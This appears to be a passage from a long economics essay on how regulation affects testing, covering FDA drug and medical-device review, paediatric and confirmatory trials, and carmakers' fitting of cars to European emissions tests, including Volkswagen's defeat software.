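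| Problem in the first application | Drugs (out of 151) |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the right dose | 24 |
| Endpoint that didn't capture a meaningful benefit | 20 |
| Conflicting results on different endpoints | 20 |
| Weaker effect than the standard treatment | 20 |
| Conflicting results between trials, sites or groups of patients | 17 |
| Study patients unlike the likely users | 11 |

Sacks and colleagues note that companies often fix the dose early and seldom compare doses formally in phase 3. This is understandable, because each extra dose group costs money and a high dose may offer the best chance of reaching the primary endpoint. But patients with a chronic disease would benefit from knowing the lowest dose that works, and most of the drugs for which the FDA wanted more work on dosing were for chronic conditions such as epilepsy and asthma.

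Safety problems contributed to 80 of the failures and effectiveness problems to 89, with 41 drugs in both groups. Of the drugs with only a safety problem, 61.5 per cent eventually won approval, compared with 31.3 per cent of those with only an effectiveness problem. A company can sometimes address a safety risk through warnings or restrictions, which can't fix a lack of effectiveness.

A failed application doesn't always mean the testing was careless. A company that has already paid for phase 3 may submit a disappointing result because filing costs little by comparison and the agency might accept it. The study by Sacks and colleagues also relies on the agency's own account of what was missing. Still, talking with the agency earlier could have prevented mistakes such as a wrong dose or a badly chosen endpoint, and Sacks and colleagues recommend doing so.

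### Children as an unreviewed risk

For decades the FDA approved drugs based on adult trials and didn't ask about children, though doctors then gave them many of the same drugs. The pharmacologist John Wilson reported in 1975 that 78 per cent of the drugs in the 1973 edition of the standard American prescribing reference either carried a disclaimer about children or lacked adequate dosing information for them. A later survey found 81 per cent in the 1991 edition, so thirty years of required review had done very little for these patients.

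This is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems, because two surveys from after 1962 can't show whether companies moved effort away from children when the review of adult trials became stricter. Companies had other reasons to avoid testing on children. The market was usually small, the ethical problems were serious, and a disclaimer on the label gave some protection in court. In the earlier two-risk model, the firm's own loss from a paediatric fault may have been low all along.

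The effect of changing the incentives is clearer. From 1997, a company that carried out the paediatric studies the FDA requested received six extra months of protection from competitors for the whole product, including sales to adults. Congress renewed the reward in 2002, and the Government Accountability Office (2007), Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Pediatric Drug Research*. Between 2002 and 2005, companies agreed to 173 of the FDA's 214 requests for studies of drugs still under patent. They accepted one of 16 requests for drugs whose patents had expired, which had no protection left to extend. About 87 per cent of the drugs that earned the reward got new labelling, often because the studies had shown that children were receiving an ineffective drug, a wrong dose or a drug with unknown side effects.

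The contrast between 173 of 214 and 1 of 16 is unusually clean evidence on incentives for this field, because the doctors, the children and the lawsuits were much the same for both kinds of drug. But the reward was poorly matched to its purpose, since its value depended on how many adults bought the drug. In *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, Jennifer Li and colleagues (2007) estimated net returns for nine drugs that ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of about $508 million.

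The FDA tried to make paediatric studies compulsory in 1998, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that the agency lacked the authority. Congress granted that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. The Act required paediatric studies only for the disease the drug was meant to treat in adults, so a medicine for prostate cancer needed none, even if it might also work against a childhood tumour. Congress closed this gap for many cancer drugs in 2017.

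The FDA can also let a company postpone paediatric studies until after the drug is approved for adults, and companies have been slow to finish these postponed studies. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2019), in *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies*, followed 222 compulsory studies for drugs and uses that the FDA approved between 2007 and 2014. After a median of nearly seven years, companies had completed 34 per cent of them, and the share of labels with any information on children had risen from 16 to 41 per cent. The FDA can send a public letter to a company that misses its deadline, but the law doesn't allow it to withdraw approval for that reason.

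### Trials that come after approval

Accelerated approval shows the effect of timing on a much larger scale. The FDA created this route in 1992, under pressure from patients, for drugs against serious diseases. A company can start selling a drug once it shows an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that the agency thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

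Once a drug is on sale, finishing the confirmatory trial quickly no longer gets the company to market sooner. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and the company thinks the trial has a 10 per cent chance of failing and ending sales. Delaying the trial by a year then protects about $20 million in expected income. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent, the delay protects $100 million. Companies with the most doubtful drugs therefore have the strongest reason to delay, even though those are the drugs patients most need tested quickly.

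The record fits this prediction. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that, of 104 drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, in some cases by more than five years. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and had converted to regular approval by August 2024. Uses with a low clinical benefit or a safety concern at the start tended to convert later, and the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials first.

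That pattern could arise even if companies don't stall on purpose. A small benefit takes more patients and more time to detect, as the sample-size formula shows. Patients may also refuse to enter a trial that could give them the older treatment when a doctor can already prescribe the new one. Some trials are also planned to take years. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which covers drugs that won early approval based on trials without a comparison group, the FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2 per cent of the confirmatory trials. A company can meet such a deadline and still leave doctors unsure of a drug's benefit for five years.

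In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 63 per cent had regular approval, 22 per cent had been withdrawn and 15 per cent were still pending. Only 43 per cent had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Some drugs thus moved to regular approval based on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows again.

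In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report their progress about every six months, makes it a violation not to pursue the trial diligently, and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Under the old procedure, the FDA didn't withdraw its approval of Makena, a drug against premature birth, until April 2023, although a trial had shown no benefit in 2019. The agency first used the new procedure in February 2024, to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug that its maker had already stopped selling in the United States.

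Requiring an early start is the most promising of these changes, because it commits the company to the trial while it still needs the FDA's approval. FDA officials reported in 2022 that when a confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, drugs that failed left the market after a median of 3.8 years, compared with 7.3 years when it wasn't. Companies that start early may differ in other ways, so a legal requirement might achieve less than this gap suggests. The figures on trial completion so far come almost entirely from drugs approved before the reform.

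### Whether companies would have run the trials anyway

A sceptic could argue that large trials would have become normal without any law, because drug companies want doctors to prescribe their products, insurers to pay for them and courts to side with them when something goes wrong. Grabowski and colleagues cite Dr Pettinga of the drug company Eli Lilly, who argued that companies would have routinely adopted advances in the study of harmful effects without a legal requirement. In Britain, the research cost of a new drug nearly tripled before the government demanded proof of effectiveness, which gives his argument some support.

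Companies have also run very large trials that approval didn't depend on. American regulators approved Merck's drug simvastatin in 1991 because it lowered cholesterol. By then the company was paying for a trial in 4,444 Scandinavian patients to see whether the drug saved lives. In 1994 the investigators reported 30 per cent fewer deaths among patients taking it, which helped to persuade doctors who had doubted that lowering cholesterol was worthwhile. But Merck stood to gain a huge market and had good reason to expect a favourable result.

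Where companies had less to gain, they often didn't test. A 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case involved a firm that sold products containing a substance from citrus fruit. When the FDA demanded adequate and well-controlled studies, the firm submitted none, and the agency withdrew its approvals. Roughly 1,050 older products failed the FDA's review. They too had been on sale to doctors who could have asked for better evidence.

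American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that the FDA has never assessed. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, David Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that 21 per cent of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were for such purposes, and that 73 per cent of those had little or no scientific support. Public insurers also pay for some drugs without waiting for trials to confirm their benefits. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue confirmatory trials, according to the inspector general's 2022 report.

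Lawsuits give drug companies more reason to look for harm than to prove a benefit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval doesn't generally protect the maker of a brand-name drug from claims over inadequate warnings, so companies still have a legal motive to search for side effects. But a patient who takes a harmless but ineffective drug has little to sue for, and often won't know that it didn't work. The argument that companies would have tested anyway is therefore weakest for proof that a drug works, which is the main requirement Congress added in 1962.

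## Medical devices that were moved to lighter review

Nobody can directly check Dr Pettinga's claim that drug companies would have adopted better safety testing without a law, because Congress has never lifted the requirement. But the FDA has moved whole types of medical device to lighter review while leaving similar types under the old rules, so economists can compare the two groups.

### What each class has to show

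Since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into narrow types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and assigned each type to one of three classes by risk. There are now more than 5,500 types. Parker Rogers (2025) reports in *Regulating the Innovators* that about 41 per cent of them are in Class I, 56 per cent in Class II and 2 per cent in Class III.

Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors. The maker registers with the FDA and follows general rules, such as those on labelling. About 90 per cent of Class I device types are exempt from any further step before sale, so the maker largely decides what to test.

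Class II devices usually need *510(k) clearance*, for which the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Laboratory tests of strength or accuracy are often enough, and only a small share of submissions contain clinical data. Many device types are also subject to *special controls*, such as a performance standard or testing guidance for every maker. Equivalence to an older device proves little if nobody tested the older one properly. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, judged the process insufficient to assure safety.

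Class III holds the riskiest devices, and novel ones generally start there too. Class III devices need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, generally through clinical trials. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) submission.

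The costs to firms differ less than the hours. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young device companies, in which the average reported cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one with premarket approval. These figures are rough, because companies answering a survey about regulation have a reason to give high ones. But a move from Class III to Class II clearly saves a firm a lot of money, mainly because it no longer has to run a large trial. A move from Class II to Class I usually means the firm no longer has to show the FDA any test results before sale.

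### Comparing the types that moved with those that stayed

Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. He left out changes that companies had petitioned for, because a company may petition when it already has a product waiting. Patent filings for the petitioned device types did jump in the year of the announcement.

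He also studied a larger group of device types, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. For the 1996 round, the agency used an internal score that combined reported deaths and injuries with a device's expected use and benefits. Companies didn't know the cutoff in advance, so they could hardly have prepared for it.

The timing of the other moves was also hard to predict. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for daily-wear contact lenses, partly because the evidence it needed was in makers' confidential applications. Extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III, so they are a natural comparison for daily-wear lenses.

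Rogers used three comparison groups in all. One consists of types that treat similar conditions, like the extended-wear lenses. Another consists of types that the FDA reclassified only later, which suggests that they too were borderline cases. The third, which he prefers, matches each reclassified type with two others that had similar figures in the five years before the change. The table gives the extra change in the reclassified types, compared with the matched ones:

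| Per device type per year | III to II: average before | III to II: change | II to I: average before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6* | 16.5 | +10.4 |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4* | 7.5 | +5.4* |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0* | no data | no data |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0* | 0.14 | −1.8* |
| Reported life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.7 | 0.07 | −0.7 |
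| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 | 0.21 | −0.4 |

An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

There is strong evidence that moving devices from Class III to Class II increased innovation. Patents and device submissions rose by 140 to 337 per cent, depending on the measure and the comparison group, and later inventors cited the new patents more often. Submissions rose most among firms with little experience of the FDA, by about 850 per cent in the least experienced quarter compared with about 50 per cent in the most experienced. Any change in safety therefore reflects the arrival of new firms as well as changes in how existing firms tested.

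The evidence on prices is weaker. Rogers didn't have reliable data on what hospitals paid for devices, so he used insurance payments for outpatient procedures that depend on them. After the move to Class I, these payments fell by about 27 per cent relative to similar procedures when he used an AI model to match 15 device types to procedures, but by about 13 per cent when he used matches made by human experts.

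He found no clear change in prices after the move from Class III to Class II. A Cato Institute brief on the February 2023 version of his study had reported that prices for these devices fell by 40 per cent, based on claims from a university hospital system. That such a large effect disappeared is a reason not to put too much weight on any single estimate in the study.

### Did patients come to more harm?

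Rogers concludes that severe adverse events didn't increase after either kind of move. His estimates for moves from Class III to Class II are less reassuring than that conclusion. With matched comparisons, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type. The other two comparison groups give increases of similar size, which are significant under an alternative method but not in his main analysis. The estimates for deaths also show increases in all three comparisons, but are too uncertain to establish a rise. In slides for an earlier version, Rogers used the heading "Down-Regulation May Decrease Product Safety".

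Hospitalisations could have risen even if the risk per patient stayed constant, because many more products came onto the market and doctors may have used them on more patients. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to procedures, too few to adjust for how often the devices were used. So the study doesn't establish whether dropping the large trials made these devices riskier.

In his rough calculation of costs and benefits, he counts about one additional death a year per device type, at a cost of $10.8 million, although the confidence interval includes zero. He estimates the benefits from new patents at $32 million, assuming that 20 per cent of a patent's private value is a gain to society and the rest comes at the expense of other firms. The costs and benefits would be equal if that share were about 7 per cent. Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution,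 questioned the 20 per cent figure when he discussed an earlier version of the study.

Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* describes a different problem with the apparent improvement after the move to Class I. Reported hospitalisations averaged only 0.14 a year before the change, so they could not have fallen by 1.8. They fell only relative to the comparison types, whose reports must have risen a lot.

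A change in the data may explain much of that rise. The adverse-event reports come from an FDA database that didn't include manufacturers' reports until 1996, the year the agency moved many of these device types to lighter review. Suppose two groups of devices each have 0.1 reported hospitalisations a year under the old system, and adding manufacturers' reports raises the figure to 1 for the reclassified group and 3 for the comparison group. The method would then show an improvement of 2, even if the devices hadn't changed and the reclassified group had always had fewer of the injuries that manufacturers report. The similar trends before 1996 are only weak evidence against this explanation, because the old system recorded too few events for a difference to show.

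Fiedler suggested looking only at kinds of report that the database had covered consistently. In his 2025 version, Rogers separated reports by source and found that serious reports from hospitals and others also fell relative to the comparison group. He also looked at recalls, which are harder to hide. The reclassified types had about 0.5 fewer recalls a year in the long run, about half the comparison group's average. But the recall data begin in 2000, after the changes, and the two groups had similar numbers of recalls until about seven years after reclassification.

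Another weakness is that the number of reports depends partly on how closely the authorities check that manufacturers report. In a 2018 report, the FDA claimed that its focus on adverse-event reporting during inspections had increased the number of reports, according to FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Enforcement and Quality Report* (2018). If the agency paid less attention to makers of exempt devices, they might report fewer injuries. Rogers replies that the law requires manufacturers to report serious events for devices of every class, with criminal penalties if they don't.

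Given these checks, the 1990s exemptions probably didn't make simple, familiar devices more dangerous. The claim that these devices became much safer depends on less reliable data. Fiedler also doubted that the Class III results would apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA had picked types with very different risk profiles.

### When lawsuits take over from the reviewer

Rogers explains the improvement mainly through liability. American patients usually bring injury claims under state law, and FDA review can block some of them. The leading case is *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. A balloon catheter with premarket approval had burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart, and he and his wife sued the maker over the catheter's design, among other things.

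The 1976 device law bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones. The Court reasoned that premarket approval sets federal requirements for the specific device, since the maker can't change the approved design in ways that affect safety without the FDA's permission. A jury that found the design unsafe would impose a different requirement under state law, so the claim couldn't proceed. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements, for example by building the device differently from the approved design. Makers of brand-name drugs have much less protection, as the Court's 2009 ruling on warnings shows.

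As in the earlier two-risk model, a firm with this protection has less reason to look for faults outside the review. Rogers's theoretical model describes the extreme case, in which the firm does exactly the safety work that the regulator demands, because customers can't see any extra work and the courts won't punish its absence. The firm may do more safety work after the FDA lifts both the review and the protection, provided that the old requirement was low and the expected damages are high. Real firms also worry about recalls and their reputation.

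Rogers's evidence on liability comes from Class II devices in the 1990s and doesn't measure the effect of *Riegel* itself. Many courts at that time treated 510(k) clearance as a defence too, but makers of exempt Class I devices had no such defence. The response to exemption was greater among large firms, which can afford to pay damages, as Shavell's work would predict. The probability that a large firm filed at least one patent mentioning safety rose by more than 150 per cent. Small firms had smaller increases and a smaller fall in serious events.

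The second test uses a 2015 round of exemptions covering more than 200 device types. Most of these devices had already lost their legal protection by then, so exempting them removed the review without adding liability. Serious events and recalls didn't change significantly. Rogers takes this as evidence that liability, not extra competition, had made the earlier devices safer. But Fiedler's explanation predicts the same contrast, because the database didn't go through a similar change in 2015. The 2015 result is more useful as evidence about the review. If 510(k) submissions had been catching many dangerous faults in these types, ending them should have led to more injuries or recalls, but Rogers found no significant increase in either.

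*Medtronic v. Lohr* also complicates the liability argument. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled in June 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block injury claims, because it tests whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. The ruling exposed Class II makers to lawsuits at almost the same time as the first round of exemptions. The newly exempt devices therefore faced a large increase in liability compared with devices that had always been in Class I, but much of that increase would have come from *Lohr* even without the exemption. Device types that stayed in Class II until 2019 also lost their protection through *Lohr*, so they are a better comparison for isolating the effect of exemption. Compared with these, the fall in hospitalisations is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the fall in deaths isn't significant.

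For moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers expects liability to change little, since special controls often preserve some protection. In these moves, general standards replace the review of each device, and this should work better once makers and regulators know how that type of device tends to fail. To test this, he compared device types by years since introduction. The older a type was when the FDA moved it, the more the share of its reported events that were serious tended to fall. For moves to Class II, each additional decade lowered the estimated effect on this share by about 5 percentage points. The estimated effect changes from an increase to a decrease at about 30 years for moves to Class II and 63 years for moves to Class I.

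Using these ages as rules would be a mistake. The first estimate rests on 25 device types, and the second is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Rogers notes that more than 80 per cent of current Class III types are over 30 years old and sees many of them as candidates for lighter review. But the FDA has left them in Class III for decades, perhaps because it knows of dangers that their age doesn't reflect.

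None of these data show how much testing the firms did. Rogers has no data on testing budgets or staff numbers, and no record of whether makers kept running trials after they became optional. His closest measure of safety effort is whether any patent for a device type in a given year used words such as "hazard" or "injury". One of these patents describes an alarm for excess pressure in medical gas gauges. The share of device types with at least one such patent in a year roughly doubled from about 5 per cent after the move to Class I. These patents suggest that inventors were thinking about safety, but a firm could file them while cutting its testing staff. After the move to Class II, the main measure rose but two alternative versions fell, so it is weak evidence of how firms replaced the missing trials.

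### Paperwork and testing

Device makers must also document how they control quality in their factories. These rules apply to finished devices in general and continue after release, so they aren't part of premarket review. They are still useful evidence on whether outside checks take staff time away from finding faults, because inspectors see mostly records.

The FDA began to worry about this problem around 2011. Its report *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality* drew on interviews with experts and companies and on a scan of its adverse-event and recall databases (Newberger, *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality*, 2011). According to Infection Control Today's *FDA Cites Gaps in Medical Device Quality* (2011), serious adverse events had outpaced the industry's growth by 8 per cent a year. That figure may reflect worsening quality, better reporting or wider use of riskier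 devices, and it doesn't show that paperwork was the cause.

In the same year the agency started a programme called Case for Quality, which treats compliance with the rules as a baseline and promotes practices that go further. On its *Case for Quality* page, the FDA reports that makers which focused on managing quality risks often received fewer complaints, opened fewer investigations and had lower quality-related costs than their competitors. The page gives no figures. These makers may also have been better run in general, so the comparison can't show that other firms would get the same benefits by changing their priorities.

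Since 2009 the FDA had asked firms to respond within 15 working days to the list of problems that an inspector leaves behind. Steven Silverman, who ran compliance at the agency's device centre, worried that this deadline "may prevent firms from taking time for a greater root cause assessment", according to Citeline's *Root Cause Analysis A Key Element Of FDA's 'Case For Quality'*. For example, a firm that has to explain three mislabelled boxes in that time may correct the labels and retrain one worker without asking why its labelling system allowed the error. Silverman didn't say how many firms had cut their assessments short.

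An opinion column in Citeline's *The Case For Quality* said that executives can see what penalties cost their competitors, but the value of better quality is hard to quantify. It added that most device inspections look only at compliance. This is another example of the multitask problem, in which documentation is the task that is easy to measure.

The FDA's most detailed response is its guidance on *validation*, the work of showing that software does what the firm needs it to do. The guidance covers software that runs a production line or tracks complaints, but not software inside the device itself. The FDA published a draft in September 2022 and a final version in September 2025. On 3 February 2026, it replaced that version with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which refers to the new quality rules that took effect the day before.

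Under the guidance, a maker should consider what would happen if a function failed. If the failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, the maker should test the function more rigorously and collect more evidence. Otherwise it can do less. One of the FDA's examples is software that orders materials for a production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a software error would cause a delay but probably no injury, so moderate effort is enough. If the software also does the checking, the maker should treat it as high-risk.

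The guidance also accepts *unscripted testing*, in which the tester doesn't follow written steps, so an experienced tester can guess where the software is likely to fail and try to break it. The older habit is to write out every step and expected result in advance. Testers then spend much of their day preparing and signing documents, and a test finds only the kinds of fault that its author thought of. Firms can also rely on their software suppliers' validation work instead of repeating it.

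The FDA offers little evidence that the old approach displaced testing. Its background section reports that manufacturers wanted clearer expectations and a more flexible way to validate software that changes often. The agency says it believes a risk-based approach would focus their quality work better. The section doesn't report how many hours firms spent on documents, how many faults they missed or whether firms that tried the new approach found more of them. The manufacturers know their work well, but they also save money if the FDA asks for fewer documents. The same weakness affects a survey of 110 device professionals described in a MedTech Intelligence column about compliance as an obstacle to quality.

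Paperwork could plausibly take time away from testing, and both the regulator and the industry believe it does, but nobody has measured how much. In a better test, some plants would adopt the new approach earlier than others, and researchers would compare the two groups' testing hours, faults found before shipment and complaints afterwards.

RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* reports that the new quality rules let inspectors read the internal audits in which a company looks for its own weaknesses. These audits used to be confidential. Access to them could expose firms that knew about a fault and did nothing, but it also gives auditors a reason to write down less. The FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rules by early May 2026.

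## Car emissions and the European official test

Evidence of fitting to the test is clearer for cars than for medical devices. A new car's official fuel consumption comes from a laboratory test, and anyone with enough records of owners' fuel use can compare it with consumption on the road. Researchers have done this for cars sold in Europe since the late 1990s.

### How a model gets approved

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the European Union without *type approval*, which an authority grants after tests on sample cars. The maker can apply in any member state, and the approval is valid in all of them. The authority usually leaves the testing to a *technical service*, such as one of Germany's TÜV companies, which runs the tests or watches the maker run them in the maker's own laboratory. The maker chooses and pays the technical service, so a strict service risks losing customers to a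 lenient one. An authority in a car-producing country also has an incentive to protect jobs there. After approval, the maker certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type.

The test of fuel use and exhaust follows a *test cycle*, which sets the car's speed for every second. The car stands on rollers that resist its wheels roughly as the air and the road would. A driver follows the speeds on a screen while instruments analyse the exhaust. Measuring carbon dioxide (CO2) is practically the same as measuring fuel use. For example, a petrol car that burns 5 litres per 100 km emits about 114 grams of CO2 per kilometre.

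Until 2017, Europe's official emissions test used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of about 34 km/h. The car stood still for roughly a quarter of the time, and at one point took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h.

Regulators publish a fixed test cycle so that two laboratories get the same result for the same car and buyers can compare models. But engineers who know the speed at every second can tune the engine for the few combinations of speed and load that occur in the test. They can also repeat the test hundreds of times and keep every change that cuts emissions by even a gram, whether or not it cuts them on a motorway.

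### What the old cycle allowed

Before a car was driven through the NEDC cycle in the laboratory, its maker worked out how strongly the rollers should resist. The maker did this with a *coast-down*, in which the car rolls along a track in neutral while instruments time how quickly it slows. The resisting force equals the car's mass times its loss of speed per second. A 1,400 kg car that takes 10 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h meets a resistance of about 389 newtons. If careful preparation stretches this to 11 seconds, the figure drops to about 354 newtons, and the rollers will be 9 per cent too easy to turn at that speed.

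Makers had many ways to prepare the car and the test, which the rules either permitted or failed to rule out:

| Choice open to the maker | Why the official figure fell |
|---|---|
| Low-resistance tyres, pumped hard, for the coast-down | The car rolled further, so the rollers resisted less |
| Tape over gaps in the bodywork, no optional equipment | Less air resistance and less weight |
| A smooth track on a warm day | Less rolling resistance and thinner air |
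| A weight just inside a weight class | A 1,305 kg car counted as 1,250 kg, but a slightly heavier one as 1,360 kg |
| A laboratory near the permitted maximum of 30 °C | Warm oil causes less friction after a cold start |
| A fully charged battery at the start | The engine did little work to generate electricity |
| Driving at the lower edge of the speed tolerance | Gentler driving needs less energy |
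| The declared value | The maker could declare up to 4 per cent less than the test had measured |

Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, describes the result as a "golden vehicle", a single car that the maker optimises for the test. Each trick had a small effect, but the effects multiplied. If five tricks each cut measured emissions by 4 per cent (an invented figure), a car that would otherwise test at 150 g/km gets an official value of 122 g/km, and its emissions on the road are 23 per cent higher than that. The buyer gets none of these savings, because the tape and the special tyres stay with the test car.

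Some gap would have existed even without such preparation, because the test cycle was gentle and run with the air conditioning off, while real drivers meet hills and traffic jams. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* found that driving behaviour, vehicle configuration and traffic all have a large influence on fuel consumption. The growth of the gap is more informative than its size in any one year, because the test barely changed while the gap widened.

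### How much of the improvement was real

The longest record comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that campaigns for cleaner vehicles. Its latest analysis, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), draws on a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel. CO2 emissions on the road exceeded the official value by 4 per cent for cars from 2001 and about 37 per cent for cars from 2016. An earlier edition put the gap at 8 per cent in 2001 and 38 per cent in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*. The exact size of the gap depends on whose cars are in the sample, but it rises steeply in both analyses.

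Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?*, measured the gap independently using Dutch fuel card data. Drivers enter their odometer reading when they pay, so dividing the litres bought by the distance driven since the last visit gives the fuel consumption. After removing implausible entries, they had data on 24 million visits by 266,616 drivers. The average gap was about 8 per cent for models released in 1998 and only 13 per cent for those released in 2006, but then rose to 22 per cent for 2009 models, 30 per cent for 2011 and 53 per cent for 2014. People whose employer pays for fuel may drive less economically, which could raise the overall level of the gap, but this hardly explains why it suddenly began to grow faster after 2006.

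Low official emissions figures became much more valuable to carmakers at that time. In 2007 the European Commission proposed that each maker's new cars emit no more than 130 g/km of CO2 on average, with an adjustment for weight, and the rule became fully binding in 2015. A maker that stayed at the 2007 average of 146 g/km would have owed a penalty of €1,280 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars by their official CO2 figures, which gave buyers another reason to want a low number.

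Reynaert estimated how much of the resulting improvement occurred in actual driving. Official emissions of new cars fell by 14 per cent between 2007 and 2011. He first checked whether makers had achieved this by selling smaller or less powerful cars. Using sales data from seven countries, he related each car's emissions to its power, weight and size, and let this relationship shift from year to year. A downward shift means that a car of the same size and power emits less than before, which looks like better technology. These shifts accounted for essentially the whole fall, since the cars had become slightly heavier and more powerful.

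He then repeated the calculation for the cars with fuel-card data, using consumption on the road instead of the official values. After the 2007 announcement, the yearly improvement was 2.6 percentage points faster than before on official values, but only 0.8 points faster on the road. From estimates like these, Reynaert concludes that about 30 per cent of the additional improvement was real and 70 per cent was what he calls gaming.

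The 70 per cent refers only to the acceleration in improvement, and makers would have improved their cars somewhat anyway. His estimates for the same group of cars imply an average improvement from 2008 to 2011 of about 3.5 per cent a year in the official test and about 1.5 per cent a year on the road, so roughly two-fifths of the total improvement was real.

He also defines gaming by its result, as any gain in the rating that doesn't appear on the road. This includes the tape and the tyres, but it can also include legitimate technology that suits the test. A system that stops the engine at red lights does save fuel, but it saves more in a test where the car stands still for a quarter of the time than on a motorway commute. "Fitting to the test" therefore describes the 70 per cent better than "cheating".

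Reynaert built a model of the car market and simulated the standard on its own, to separate its effect from those of the recession and the new national taxes. In the simulation that used the observed split between real and apparent improvement, actual emissions fell by 5 per cent, against a target of 18 per cent. According to Reynaert, stricter enforcement would have led makers to adopt costlier technology and buyers to pay more, but the reductions in CO2 and other harms would have made the policy worthwhile overall.

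Buyers had little reason to object to the weak version. Fitting a car to the test cost less than improving it, and Reynaert and Sallee find that even buyers fooled by the official figures usually gained more from the lower prices than they lost by misjudging fuel costs. Honest makers also came under pressure. The policy roughly tripled what a single maker could gain from gaming while its competitors stayed honest, according to the summary Reynaert and Sallee wrote for the Cato Institute.

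### Volkswagen's test mode

Type approval also limits nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs and that diesel engines produce in large amounts. A maker can reduce them by feeding exhaust back into the engine, by trapping them, or by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. Each method has drawbacks, such as higher fuel use, faster wear of the particle filter or a urea tank to refill. A diesel car is therefore cheaper to run and more pleasant to own when its controls remove less NOx.

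In the mid-2000s Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) was about 43 milligrams per kilometre. Europe's limit from 2009 was 180. According to facts the company admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US government, its engineers realised that they couldn't build a diesel engine that met the American limit and would still attract enough customers, so they wrote software that detected the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. During the test, a car on rollers follows a known speed pattern without anyone turning the wheel. The software turned the NOx controls fully on when the readings matched the test, and turned them down on the road.

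Road tests by outsiders exposed the fraud. The ICCT thought that American rules had produced cleaner diesels than European ones and paid West Virginia University to confirm it. In 2013 the university's researchers fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted up to 35 times the permitted NOx and a Volkswagen Passat up to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in the California regulator's laboratory.

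Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall with new software. The regulator retested the cars, found that they still polluted too much, and wouldn't let the company's 2016 diesel models go on sale without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

According to the plea agreement, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars around 2012. The engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the hardware. They kept the deception in place and made the software better at recognizing steering movements, so that it would leave test mode more reliably.

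The demanding American limit does not fully explain the company's cheating, since the BMW mostly met it on the same kind of roads with a larger and more expensive system. A better system would have cut into the profit on a cheap car, and no regulator was routinely measuring NOx on the road. Under those conditions, the company had more to gain from a few lines of software than from years of work on the exhaust.

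Diesel cars in Europe exceeded emission limits on the road even without software like Volkswagen's. In 2016, after the scandal, the British government tested 37 diesel models and found no other maker using Volkswagen's method. But cars approved under the newest limit of 80 milligrams emitted on average about six times that amount on the road. The Commission's own scientists had reported in 2011 that road emissions were far above the limits. A later inquiry by the European Parliament, cited by Reynaert, blamed the car-producing countries for failing to detect and respond to such practices in time.

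### Optimisation, defeat devices and fraud

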